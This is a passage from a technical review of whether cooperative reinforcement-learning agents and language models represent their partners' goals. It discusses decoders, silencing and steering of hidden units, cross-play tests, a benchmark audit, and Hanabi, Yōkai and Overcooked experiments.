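In UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, senior author Weizhe Hong calls the finding "a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system" processes social information. Shared activity may well be common among interacting agents, but if it also appears in two agents that react only to distance, we can't use it to determine whether either represents the other's intention.

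### Units that respond to self and other

Mirror neurons, first found in monkeys, respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for a similar overlap within a single network. Wyrick trained small networks to choose moves for Frog in a game with another character, Toad. The networks learned from about six million game states, each labelled with approximately the best move, so they never interacted with a partner.

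Wyrick measured how much each unit's average activity rose when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and used the smaller rise as the unit's score. One unit's activity rose from 0.003 to 0.054 for Frog and to 0.039 for Toad, which gives a score of about 0.037. A unit that responds to only one character scores close to zero or below.

However, the input used the number 9 for distress in either character, so a unit that detects a 9 anywhere would get a high score without representing Frog or Toad. Such a unit should respond even more strongly to two 9s, and this unit's response rose to 0.129 when both characters were in distress. A better test would give each character's distress its own code, so that a unit could not respond to both by detecting a single number.

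## Silencing and altering the network's partner signals

To find out whether an agent uses the partner information that a decoder finds, researchers have to change the network's activity.

### Why a network may ignore what a decoder finds

The agents of Jiang and colleagues show how much activity an action can ignore. Each network turns its 256 hidden units into scores for five possible actions:

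$$a_t = W h_t + b$$

$W$ has one row of weights for each of the five actions, so the scores depend on only five weighted sums of the 256 hidden units. The hidden state can therefore change in at least 251 independent directions without changing any of these sums. Such a change can still matter later, because each hidden state feeds into the next, but only if it eventually changes one of the sums.

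Suppose two units both become more active when the partner heads left, the first more reliably. A decoder will put most of its weight on the first unit. If the agent's action depends only on the second, changing the first won't affect that action, but this doesn't show that the agent ignores where its partner is going.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap in a language model moving alone through a grid with a key and a locked door. Decoders applied to the model's activity before it began to reason identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. But editing its activity during reasoning gave only limited control over its next move. In three failures the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way but walked into it anyway.

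Silencing units shows which behaviour depends on them. Researchers can also test use by adding a decoded direction to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha w_k$$

Here $w_k$ contains the decoder's weights for goal $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the agent uses the direction $w_k$ as its estimate of the partner's goal, it should act as if the partner had goal $k$, which is a more specific prediction than a drop in performance.

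### Silencing the hold and proceed units

Jiang and colleagues silenced two groups of units, which they chose by comparing each unit's activity with the agents' distances from their ports. "Hold" units tracked the difference between the two distances and were most active when the agent was near its port and its partner was far from its own. "Proceed" units tracked both distances and were most active when both agents were near their ports. The names describe what the agent should do in each situation, but the researchers did not choose the units for their effect on the agent's actions.

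The researchers ranked the units by the strength of these correlations and silenced up to 40 in each agent's network. With proceed units silenced, the agents poked 73% less often, and misses did not increase. With hold units silenced, they poked about as often as before but missed more. Correct pokes fell in both cases. Silencing the same number of random units had little effect.

General damage to the network is unlikely to produce two such different failures. The hold result is especially informative because the agents could still reach their ports and poke but got worse at waiting. An agent following the distance rule would fail the same way if it could no longer tell that its partner was farther behind.

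The proceed result is harder to interpret. Cooperating agents approach their ports together, so a unit that tracks only the agent's own distance will also correlate with its partner's distance. Silencing such units might just stop the agent from finding its own port. Researchers could check this by silencing only units whose activity changes with the partner's distance when the agent's own distance stays the same.

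Silencing random units might also have less effect because their activity varies less. Jiang and colleagues silenced enough random units to match the variance of the hold and proceed units, and the effect was still small. But they drew these units from those with no significant correlation with the distances, and a unit's variance does not measure how much it influences the action. A stricter control would also match the units' weights in the five action scores.

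Because the researchers silenced units in both agents, the results don't show which agent's behaviour changed first. If one agent stopped poking, even a partner with no silenced units might wait longer and poke less. Silencing units in only one agent at a time would separate the direct effect of silencing from the partner's response.

The experiment is good evidence that the agents use the relation between the two distances. It doesn't show whether they represent the partner's goal, because that goal was always the same. A unit representing "my partner isn't ready to poke" would be active in the same situations as one representing "my partner is farther away", and silencing either would cause early pokes.

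*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that includes the nose-poke experiments, also describes agents with two attention heads, which are parts of a network that select which input to emphasise. During training, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings. Silencing the partner head would be a natural next test, but it could remove information about both the partner's position and its goal.

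### Inserting a belief about the partner's corridor

Calvin Cao's *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) describes a more direct test with a hidden goal. Two agents started at the bottom of a small grid and had to reach goals at the top through left, centre and right corridors. Each agent knew its own goal but had to work out its partner's from the partner's movements. If both entered a bottleneck at once, they collided and lost points.

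Cao trained decoders to predict the partner's corridor from one agent's memory. The decoders' F1 score rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by step five. For each corridor, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of predictions of that corridor that were correct, with recall $R$, the share of partners heading there that the decoder identified:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

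Cao averaged the scores for the three corridors. The low score at the start suggests that the agent's memory did not yet contain the partner's goal. That information appeared as the partner moved.

Cao then took the decoder's direction for a corridor, scaled it to the size of the agent's memory state, and added it to that state during an episode. The agent's action probabilities changed slightly, but it did not change its route. Cao measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities $p$ after the insertion and $q$ before it:

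$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

This number is positive whenever the probabilities differ at all, so a positive value alone means little. Only the direction for the right corridor had a larger effect than a random direction (1.35 times as large).

Cao favors the explanation that the decoder found a direction the policy does not use. The agent's memory contains 2,016 numbers, which pass through several nonlinear steps and then a layer with only 256 outputs. At that layer alone, at least 1,760 independent directions of change in the input have no effect on the output. The policy might also use information about the partner that is spread across many weak signals, none of which matches the decoder's direction.

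Another possibility is that the decoder simply read the partner's visible progress. The grid was seven squares high, so after five steps the partner could be almost at its goal. Cao does not report how well a decoder would do from the partner's position alone. If the agent also relied on that position, it would have little use for an inserted belief that its partner was going right once it saw the partner in the left corridor.

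A third explanation is that the agent's own goal was already fixed, so learning that the partner was going right would not necessarily give the agent a reason to choose another corridor. It might only need to wait at a bottleneck or go around its partner. Counting collisions and delays would therefore be a fairer test than checking whether the agent changed its route.

To test the first explanation, researchers could copy the agent's entire memory state from an episode in which its partner was heading elsewhere. To test the second, they could decode the goal while partners with different goals were still in the same place. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) offers another way to look for a direction that the policy uses. It compares directions taken from a network's activity on two routes with directions adjusted to produce the desired route. The adjusted directions are chosen because they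 change behaviour, so success with one would not show that it represents a belief about the partner.

A failed insertion can also result from changing too little of the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers recorded a language model's activity on a version of a grid where the agent or its goal was somewhere else, then copied it into the model's run on the original grid. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's action in 456 runs, while copying all layers always did. But copying every layer is close to giving the model a different input, so the second result doesn't show which part of the activity mattered.

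### Why shared weights confuse the result

Cao's two agents used the same network weights, which Cao calls a "massive confound" for research on theory of mind. The problem is what the agents can learn about each other during training. Sharing weights does not reveal one agent's goal to the other in a particular episode, because each agent still has its own observations and memory. The decoder's poor score at the start suggests that the goal did not leak in some other way.

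Because both agents follow the same policy, each agent's partner does what the agent itself would do in the same position. The network may learn to recognise its own habits, such as always stepping left before entering the left corridor, and fail with a partner that moves differently. It may also represent "I am going left" and "my partner is going left" with much the same activity. This overlap could help the agent understand its partner, but it makes interventions ambiguous. If adding the "left" direction sent the agent left, the intervention might have changed the agent's own goal rather than its belief about its partner.

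Cao plans to train future agents without shared weights, as Jiang and colleagues did. Separate weights would not remove every shared habit, because agents that train together can still develop conventions. Researchers should therefore also decode the goals of unfamiliar partners and check that inserting a partner's goal leaves the agent's own goal unchanged.

### Changing the plan of a single agent

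Cao adapted a method that had worked well for an agent playing alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used the same general type of recurrent network, whose memory holds a separate group of 32 numbers for each square of the board.

For each square, their decoders predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Other decoders predicted whether it would push a box off the square and which way. Both kinds did far better when given the agent's memory than when given the raw board. The combined predictions often formed a connected path, which the researchers interpreted as the agent's plan.

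Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To redirect the agent, they added the decoder's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for a direction of travel to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Half the experiments used the agent's own route, and half used the route for a box. The table gives the success rates for altering each of the network's three layers separately, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

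| Layer | Agent's route: decoded | Agent's route: random | Box's route: decoded | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely. Almost any disturbance that keeps the agent off the short route may send it down the long one. But the decoded directions were much more reliable, and in the researchers' examples the rest of the decoded plan changed to match the new route.

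This success makes it less likely that Cao's intervention failed just because of the type of network or because it changed only one layer. But Bush and colleagues had other advantages. They altered particular squares, repeated the "never" change at every step, and worked with the agent's own future moves, which are closely tied to its next action. A partner's destination affects the agent's action only indirectly, and sometimes not at all.

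Cao also tried the method on agents trained in the cooking game Overcooked, whose networks compress the whole kitchen into 64 numbers. Adding a direction associated with dishes lowered the team's score by 20 points. The lower score could mean that the agent misjudged where a dish was, who was holding it, or what to do next. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a specific prediction about the agent's behaviour.

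### Other interventions on information about partners

The clearest successful change to a belief about another agent comes from a network that observes agents without interacting with them. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences produced by two simple interacting programs. Each program responded to the other's output and had a memory state hidden from the transformer. To predict well, the transformer had to estimate both memory states from the sequence.

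A linear decoder recovered the ideal Bayesian estimates for both programs almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the transformer's estimate for one program with an estimate from another sequence and left its estimate for the other program unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the new pair of estimates. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the network uses the estimates as probabilities.

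Some pairs of programs responded less well. The transformer did not have to act, and the hidden memory states were not goals. Even so, the experiment is a good model for research on cooperating agents, because the researchers knew exactly what the network should predict after each change.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related 2024 study in which two language models read stories about characters with false beliefs. Changing the models' activity along the directions that a decoder had linked to belief changed their answers, including on tasks the decoder had not been trained on. This suggests that the models use information about a character's beliefs to answer questions, but it does not show that they use such information when working with a partner.

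Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, intervened while two language models were playing each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chose between two actions after reading a message from the other. The researchers found a direction $d$ that separated the activity produced by messages about mutual benefit from that produced by self-interested ones. They removed it whenever a model chose an action:

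$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d$$

With $d$ scaled to length one, this removes all activity along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In one model, Qwen, removing $d$ at layer 22 raised the share of rounds in which a player switched actions from 6% to 70%. The model confidently alternated between the two actions rather than choosing at random.

Lorè and colleagues let the game continue after each change, which matters because altering one action changes what the partner does next. However, they did not compare removing the direction with removing a random one. The two kinds of message also favoured different actions, so the direction may have represented an action to take rather than the partner's intention.

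Other studies remove a whole source of information about the partner. In *MAWAM*, disabling the attention between robots reduced success in one delivery task from 95% to 39%, though each robot could still see a shared camera view. In *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing a built-in teammate predictor badly hurt agents in several team battles, but the score in Cooperative Pong rose from 54.5 to 56.3. These results show that information about partners helps in some tasks, but not whether the useful part is the partner's goal, its position or a forecast of its next move.

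### What a convincing intervention would change

The two-counter matched-cue task would allow a more precise test. In this task, only the partner's earlier choice of counter shows whether the partner is coming. Suppose the agent waits in 90% of trials after the partner visits the left counter and in 10% after it visits the right.

A researcher could now copy part of the agent's hidden state from a right-counter trial into a left-counter trial. If the agent then waited in 18% of trials, the copied activity would account for most of the difference:

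$$\frac{0.90-0.18}{0.90-0.10}=0.90$$

Copying the same activity from another left-counter trial or making random changes of the same size should leave the waiting rate near 90%. The agent should still move normally, avoid obstacles and track its partner's position.

This result alone could mean that the agent remembered the counter and had learned a rule about it. To rule this out, researchers could repeat the intervention with other signs of the goal, other responses such as clearing the path, and a blocked corridor.

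The altered belief should also respond to new evidence. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies this kind of test to a language model that tracks a series of moves. The researchers change the model's record of the current state, then check whether it applies the next moves correctly to the altered state. In the corridor, an agent made to believe that its partner will turn off should start to leave. If it then sees the partner pass the turning and continue towards the tile, it should come back and wait. If it keeps walking away, the intervention probably just pushed it towards leaving, without changing what it expected its partner to do.

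## Succeeding without tracking the partner

Researchers may find no partner model in an agent because the agent never needed one. If the best way to act is the same whatever the partner wants, an agent gains nothing by working out the partner's intentions. Many popular cooperative tasks seem to be like this, and agents can score highly in them by following a shared habit or reacting to what they currently observe.

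### What an agent can ignore

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, give the example of a driver, Alice. She has to know which side of the road other people drive on, but she can drive safely without knowing where they are going. Lauffer and colleagues call two partner policies "strategically equivalent" if exactly the same responses are best for both:

$$\pi \sim \pi' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathrm{BR}(\pi)=\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$$

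$\mathrm{BR}(\pi)$ is the set of policies that earn the agent the highest expected reward with a partner that follows $\pi$. In one game, the agent chooses A or B while its partner chooses C, D or E. Both earn a point if the agent chooses A and the partner chooses C or E, or if the agent chooses B and the partner chooses D. To find a policy in $\mathrm{BR}(\pi)$, the agent has to know whether D is more likely than C and E combined, but it gains nothing by telling C from E.

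In the nose-poke task of Jiang and colleagues, every partner was heading for its port, so an agent could use the same rule about distances with all of them. Even when partners could behave in many ways, agents that train together can avoid the need to track each other by becoming predictable.

### Blind agents in a prediction game

Tessera and colleagues showed in a 2025 case study that agents can succeed without tracking their partners, even in a task that seems to demand partner modelling. At each step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step. The team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are.

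Some of the agents were blind, meaning they received no observations, not even the time or their own past actions. The table gives each team's score after its four agents trained together, and its score when the researchers replaced two of them with partners that followed fixed patterns.

| Agents | Trained together | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
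| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The memoryless blind agents provide the strongest evidence against partner models. Their networks receive the same empty input at every step, so they produce the same action probabilities every time. They can score well only if each agent nearly always chooses one action and the others have learned to predict it. If one agent happens to favour action 3 early in training, the others get more reward for predicting 3, and because the reward is shared, the first agent learns to choose 3 even more often. Nothing inside these agents changes during an episode, so they cannot track a partner's intentions.

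With fixed partners, the recurrent agents that could see did hardly better than the blind ones. The sighted agents received information that could have helped them adapt, but training had given them little reason to use it. In the original teams, the agents' actions had little mutual information with either their observations or their hidden states.

The prediction game is unusually easy to solve by convention, because the agents choose the actions they have to predict. In a cooking task, by contrast, an agent can't deliver soup just by being predictable. But agents can sometimes succeed on established benchmarks without observing their partners, too. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) reviews evidence that, in many of a set of StarCraft battles, a policy that receives only the time step still wins some of the time. Tessera and colleagues also found that blind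 agents earned non-trivial rewards on some simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents.

### Five measures of what actions depend on

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) audited 37 benchmark scenarios to find out how common such loopholes are. A Dec-POMDP is the standard formal model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation. The researchers trained recurrent and memoryless agents that did not share weights, and examined what the agents' actions depended on.

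The first measure is the gain from memory:

$$\Delta = J(\pi_{\text{recurrent}})-J(\pi_{\text{memoryless}})$$

$J$ is a team's average return, where return is the total reward the team earns in an episode. The researchers compared matched training runs and tested whether the gain from memory was statistically significant. A gain suggests that the current observation leaves out something useful, which could be the partner's goal but could also be the partner's speed or something the agent saw earlier. Without a gain, the task may not need memory, or the agent may not have learned to use it.

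The second measure is how much the agent's action $A_t$ depends on its history $H_t$, once its current observation $O_t$ is known:

$$I(H_t;A_t\mid O_t)$$

For a recurrent network, $H_t$ is the hidden state. The researchers divided the result by the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observation is known, which gives a score from 0 to 1. They scaled the next three measures in a similar way. A high score means the agent acts on something in its memory, but this could be as simple as a count of the steps since the episode began.

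Private information flow measures whether what the partner $i$ knows helps to predict what the agent $j$ does, beyond what the agent itself knows:

$$I(\tau^i_{t-1},O^i_t;\;A^j_t\mid \tau^j_{t-1},O^j_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is a record of past observations and actions. The researchers use this measure to find tasks in which one agent's hidden information matters to another. But if calculated exactly, it should be zero for any agents that choose their actions separately. An agent's network uses only the agent's past and current observation, so once both are known, its partner's knowledge can't help predict its action. A positive estimate must therefore come from estimation error, for example because a limited sample can't fully account for a long history. It may still indicate that the two agents' situations are closely linked, but it is not evidence that one has inferred what the other knows.

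Same-step coupling measures whether the agents' simultaneous actions go together in a way that their current observations don't explain:

$$I(A^i_t;A^j_t\mid O^i_t,O^j_t)$$

Two agents that take turns at a doorway by following a rhythm they both remember could score highly on this measure. It can therefore detect some conventions, but it misses the simplest ones. If both agents' actions are fixed, as the blind agents' nearly were, they score zero because there is no uncertainty to explain.

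The last measure is directed influence over time, averaged over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau^i_{t-1};\;A^j_t\mid \tau^j_{t-1})$$

The score measures whether the partner's past helps to predict the agent's next action, given the agent's own past. Because the formula leaves out the agent's current observation, the score can reflect a partner's move that the agent has only just seen. An agent that stops whenever its partner steps back would score well, and so would one that infers its partner's plan. The score can also be positive when the partner has no influence on the agent, if both react to the same event and the partner sees it first.

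None of these formulas includes the partner's goal, so an agent could score high on any of them by following cues. For the last three measures, the audit counted a property as present if any agent, under any training method, scored above the average for data with shuffled actions. This is a low bar, so the audit's negative findings are more informative than its positive ones.

### What the 37 scenarios required

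Memory significantly improved returns in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43%. The table shows how many scenarios in each group met each criterion.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Gain from memory | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| StarCraft-style battles, redesigned maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
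| Simulated robots | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

The 43% figure depends heavily on which tasks the researchers included. The 16 Overcooked kitchens account for most of the scenarios without a gain. Without them, memory helped in 16 of 21 scenarios, or 76%. In the original kitchens, each agent can see everything, so it is not surprising that memory added little. The second version deliberately hides some information, but memory brought no significant gain there either. Private information flow appeared in 9 of the second version's 11 kitchens, compared with one of the original five, so this measure seems to respond to hidden information, even if it can't show that agents infer it.

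The three particle-world tasks, in which simple agents move around a flat surface, met all four criteria in the table, but for different reasons. In Simple Reference, each of two agents sees the other's goal and can describe it through a wide communication channel. This information is available at every step, and the agents' actions depended less on their history (a score of about 0.06) than in the other two tasks.

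In Speaker–Listener, a stationary speaker sees the goal and guides a moving listener through a much narrower channel. This task produced the most directed influence between partners, with a score above 0.15. But the listener could achieve this by learning a convention, such as "signal 2 means go to the red landmark", and simply following the speaker's instructions.

Simple Spread is the landmark-covering task in which Matiisen and colleagues decoded partners' targets. The agents can't send messages, so each must choose where to go from what it sees. Private information flow and dependence on history were both highest in this task, and directed influence was about 0.12. Landmark covering is therefore a poor example of a task that agents can solve without considering each other, even though some trained teams develop favourite landmarks. However, memory may help mainly by revealing how fast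 the partners are moving, which Matiisen and colleagues' agents did not observe directly.

Tessera and colleagues also added random noise to what memoryless agents observed. Performance fell further in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, as expected if agents in Simple Spread rely more on what they see.

### Cross-play as a test for conventions

A more direct way to expose a convention is to pair agents from different training runs. Write $S_{12}$ for the score when the first player from team 1 plays with the second player from team 2, and $S_{21}$ for the score when the first player comes from team 2 and the second from team 1. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two teams as the average of the two:

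$$\text{cross-play} = \frac{S_{12}+S_{21}}{2}$$

Self-play is the score when the players come from the same team, and cross-play is the score when they come from different teams. If average self-play is much higher than average cross-play, the agents are relying on conventions that their new partners do not share.

A game in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both the test and its limits. Two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they earn 1. A team that trains alone can always earn 2 by settling on the first or second action. But teams are equally likely to settle on either, so players from different teams score zero on average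 when paired.

Teams that always choose the third action earn 1 in both self-play and cross-play, so there is no gap between the two scores, even though neither player pays attention to the other. A small gap is therefore not evidence that agents model their partners, although a large gap is good evidence of a convention.

Researchers have used cross-play most often in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints about colour or rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a typical convention, in which hinting "blue" means that the partner should play its leftmost card. A new partner would probably think the hint was about colour.

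*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposed randomly changing the colour labels each agent sees during training, so that "blue" can't acquire a private meaning. In two-player games, agents trained this way scored 24.06 in self-play and 22.07 in cross-play. Forkel and colleagues have since raised cross-play to 24.47, with self-play at 24.48. They used a standard algorithm with an unusually large entropy bonus, which discourages agents from settling on an arbitrary convention by rewarding them for keeping their choices random during training. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) also reports that its agents score about as well in cross-play between training runs as in self-play.

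Hanabi scores therefore barely distinguish the best methods. They are also weaker evidence of partner modelling than they seem. Forkel and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a large enough entropy bonus leads every training run to the same policy. Agents with the same policy can coordinate without adapting to each other, since each new partner behaves like the old one. They still have to interpret hints, but learning the same sensible code may be enough for that.

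Memory did not significantly help Hanabi agents in the 2026 audit, but this is weak evidence about whether the game requires memory. The audit's algorithms made little use of memory in Hanabi, and agents in the 2025 study could see the entire discard pile, so they did not need to remember it.

### Yōkai and beliefs about hidden cards

In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from another cooperative card game. In the main version, two players must group nine face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then either reveals a hint card or places one on the board. A hint can show several colours and need not be true. Because the cards keep moving, players have to update their beliefs about where each colour is.

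A player can also end the game early, which earns the team many more points if the cards are already grouped but loses the game if they aren't. A team that uses every hint correctly but never ends early earns only 4 of a possible 20 points, so a good score depends on knowing when the cards are grouped. A player who has not seen every card must rely partly on what its partner's moves reveal.

The researchers trained agents with four methods. One, off-belief learning, trains agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which makes private codes less useful. The table gives average scores and the share of early endings that won the game. The off-belief learning results are from the fifth and final level of training.

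| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Early endings won, self-play | Early endings won, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning | 4.8 | 2.5 | 90% | 75% |

Five people averaged 5.7 over 25 games, but the sample is so small that this is only a rough guide. High entropy, the best method in Hanabi, came second to Other-Play here. All four methods lost points with unfamiliar partners, and the standard agents were wrong in about half the games they ended early. The same agents were usually right in self-play, so they could judge when the cards were in place, but only with a partner whose moves they had learned to interpret.

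Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained agents using Other-Play with only the colours relabelled. These agents scored 7.6 in self-play but 2.1 in cross-play. When the researchers rotated the board instead, the cross-play score rose to 4.8. Many of the agents' conventions had therefore probably depended on where cards were on the board, such as collecting cards in a particular area.

As a memory aid, these agents could see the colours of cards they had already looked at, even after the cards moved. Without this aid, Other-Play agents scored zero, and a network with a more powerful memory scored only 0.3. The main results therefore reflect how agents interpret each other's moves more than whether they can remember the cards.

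The researchers used linear decoders to read the cards' colours from the agents' hidden states. Accuracy was above chance in self-play but fell in cross-play. The agents may have had less accurate beliefs about the cards when their partner was unfamiliar. But the researchers had fitted the decoders to self-play games, so part of the drop could come from applying them to unfamiliar situations. The researchers also decoded only the colours, not what the partner knew or wanted. If a partner places an unknown card next to a blue one, an agent can conclude that the card is blue from a learned rule about moves alone.

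Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents in Yōkai do worse with partners from a different version of a program than with partners from another run of the same one. They changed details of how they implemented Other-Play. The 11 versions that played well enough averaged 4.85 when paired with each other, almost the same as the 4.89 for separate runs of one version. Cross-play between runs therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for the stricter test, at least for this method and this game.

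### A helpful act that the partner cannot see

In Yōkai, agents can see their partner's moves. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies a task in which an agent can't see its partner's most helpful act. Two agents in a grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and each agent earns another point once both doors are open. To earn that extra point, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other.

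Each agent sees only a three-by-three area. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has used it and left it there or never touched it. The researchers call the dropped key a "hidden gift".

Agents trained with each of nine learning algorithms opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Many learned to almost never drop the key. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem. Adding the agent's own last action to its input helped, but only for agents trained with a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. These agents could then use their recurrent memory to keep track of having dropped the key before the reward arrived.

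The useful information was therefore about the agent itself. An agent could succeed by fetching the key, opening its door, dropping the key and moving away, without knowing where its partner was or what its partner wanted. The earlier failures arose because the agents struggled to connect the dropped key with a later reward that depended on the partner, so these failures are not evidence that the agents lacked a partner model.

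Malenfant and Richards then adjusted the learning rule to account for how changes in the partner's policy affect the shared reward. The most stable version used the agent's own policy in place of its partner's. This version was also more reliable than an established method that uses the partner's actual policy, but it requires the shared reward to be separate from the individual rewards.

### When a task permits a shortcut

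A task permits a shortcut if some policy without a partner model scores well, but a particular agent may still have learned a policy that uses one and scores equally well. In the audit, agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, including the 21 in which memory did not significantly improve performance. Training can evidently produce dependencies that a high score does not require, and reliance on a partner model could be one of them.

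The 2025 case study also supports this reply. The recurrent networks that learned to predict partners that followed fixed cycles were the same kind as those in the original teams, but their actions depended much more on observations and memory. Such networks can therefore track their partners' behaviour, but the original teams had found an easier solution.

Agents can also get better at responding to their partners without scoring higher. Molinghen and colleagues cite work on Overcooked in which changes to training improved these responses while the reward stayed the same or fell. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular agent tracks its partner, by changing the partner or altering the agent's internal state, rather than rely on which strategies the benchmark allows.

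Researchers can also rule out some shortcuts in advance. Molinghen and colleagues did this in a grid world where agents must reach exits without touching deadly lasers. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that a teammate can pass. For each layout, the researchers used a logic solver to check whether every way of winning within a time limit required one agent to help another.

Joint success reached 79% on new layouts that teams could win without cooperating. The agents did not learn to solve layouts that required cooperation. Joint success on those never exceeded 0.4%, though some agents still reached their own exits and earned reward for it.

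Even success on those layouts would not have required a partner model. On a familiar layout, an agent could block the beam for a fixed number of steps out of habit. On a new one, it could block the beam when it saw a teammate waiting beside it. It would need to know the teammate's goal only if teammates waiting in the same place sometimes wanted to cross and sometimes didn't.

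## Training conditions that produce partner representations

Mon-Williams and colleagues changed Overcooked so that the best action depends on a trait of the partner that the agent cannot see directly. A partner may be quick at one kitchen job and slow at another, and the agent decides which job its partner does. The agent is rewarded only for cooking, not for predicting its partner.

### Partners with hidden speeds

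Making soup involves two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup, which means fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering it. The researchers trained a separate network for each subtask, froze both, and combined them into partners that differed only in how many steps they had to wait between actions on each subtask. A partner with waits of 1 and 9 steps, for example, fills pots quickly but serves slowly.

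During training, each wait was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps. In the tests, each was 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps, so some partners were faster or slower than any the agent had met. Only partners whose two waits were each 2 or 3 steps would have been familiar.

The agent had a 128-unit recurrent network and a wait of 2 steps on both subtasks. One of its actions set the partner's current subtask. With a partner that fills pots quickly but serves slowly, the agent does best to leave the ingredients to the partner and serve the soup itself. A single view of the kitchen doesn't show how fast the partner is, so the agent has to learn this as they cook.

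Three comparison agents each lacked one feature of the full setup.

| Agent | Memory | Varied partners in training | Sets partner's subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full setup | yes | yes | yes |
| Memoryless | no | yes | yes |
| One training partner | yes | no | yes |
| No influence | yes | yes | no |

The memoryless agent tests whether the current view of the kitchen is enough. The agent with one training partner has memory but never had to learn that partners differ. The agent without influence meets varied partners and can change its own behavior in response, but it can't reassign them.

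Across five kitchen layouts, agents trained with the full setup scored higher than agents without memory and agents trained with only one partner. They were also better at assigning each partner the subtask it could do faster. Their assignments therefore depended on the partner's speed, which a decoder alone could not have shown.

For each layout, the researchers trained five versions of an agent and kept the one with the highest score. The test episodes vary the starting state and the partner but all use that one network. The results show that training can produce such an agent, but not how often it does.

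### Decoding the partner's speed

To test whether the agents' memory encoded the partner's speed, the researchers ran each kind of recurrent agent with 46 partners in five layouts, using 20 random seeds per combination, for a total of 4,600 episodes per kind of agent. They averaged the hidden state from the start of an episode up to a given step, then fitted a separate linear decoder to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from that average. For each partner, they used 16 seeds to fit the decoders and the other four to test them.

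At the start of an episode, the decoders did no better than decoders fitted to random numbers. Their accuracy in decoding speed then rose for all three kinds of agent. It was highest for agents trained in the full setup, lower for agents trained with only one partner, and lowest for agents without influence. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents develop partner models when they can use them to allocate tasks.

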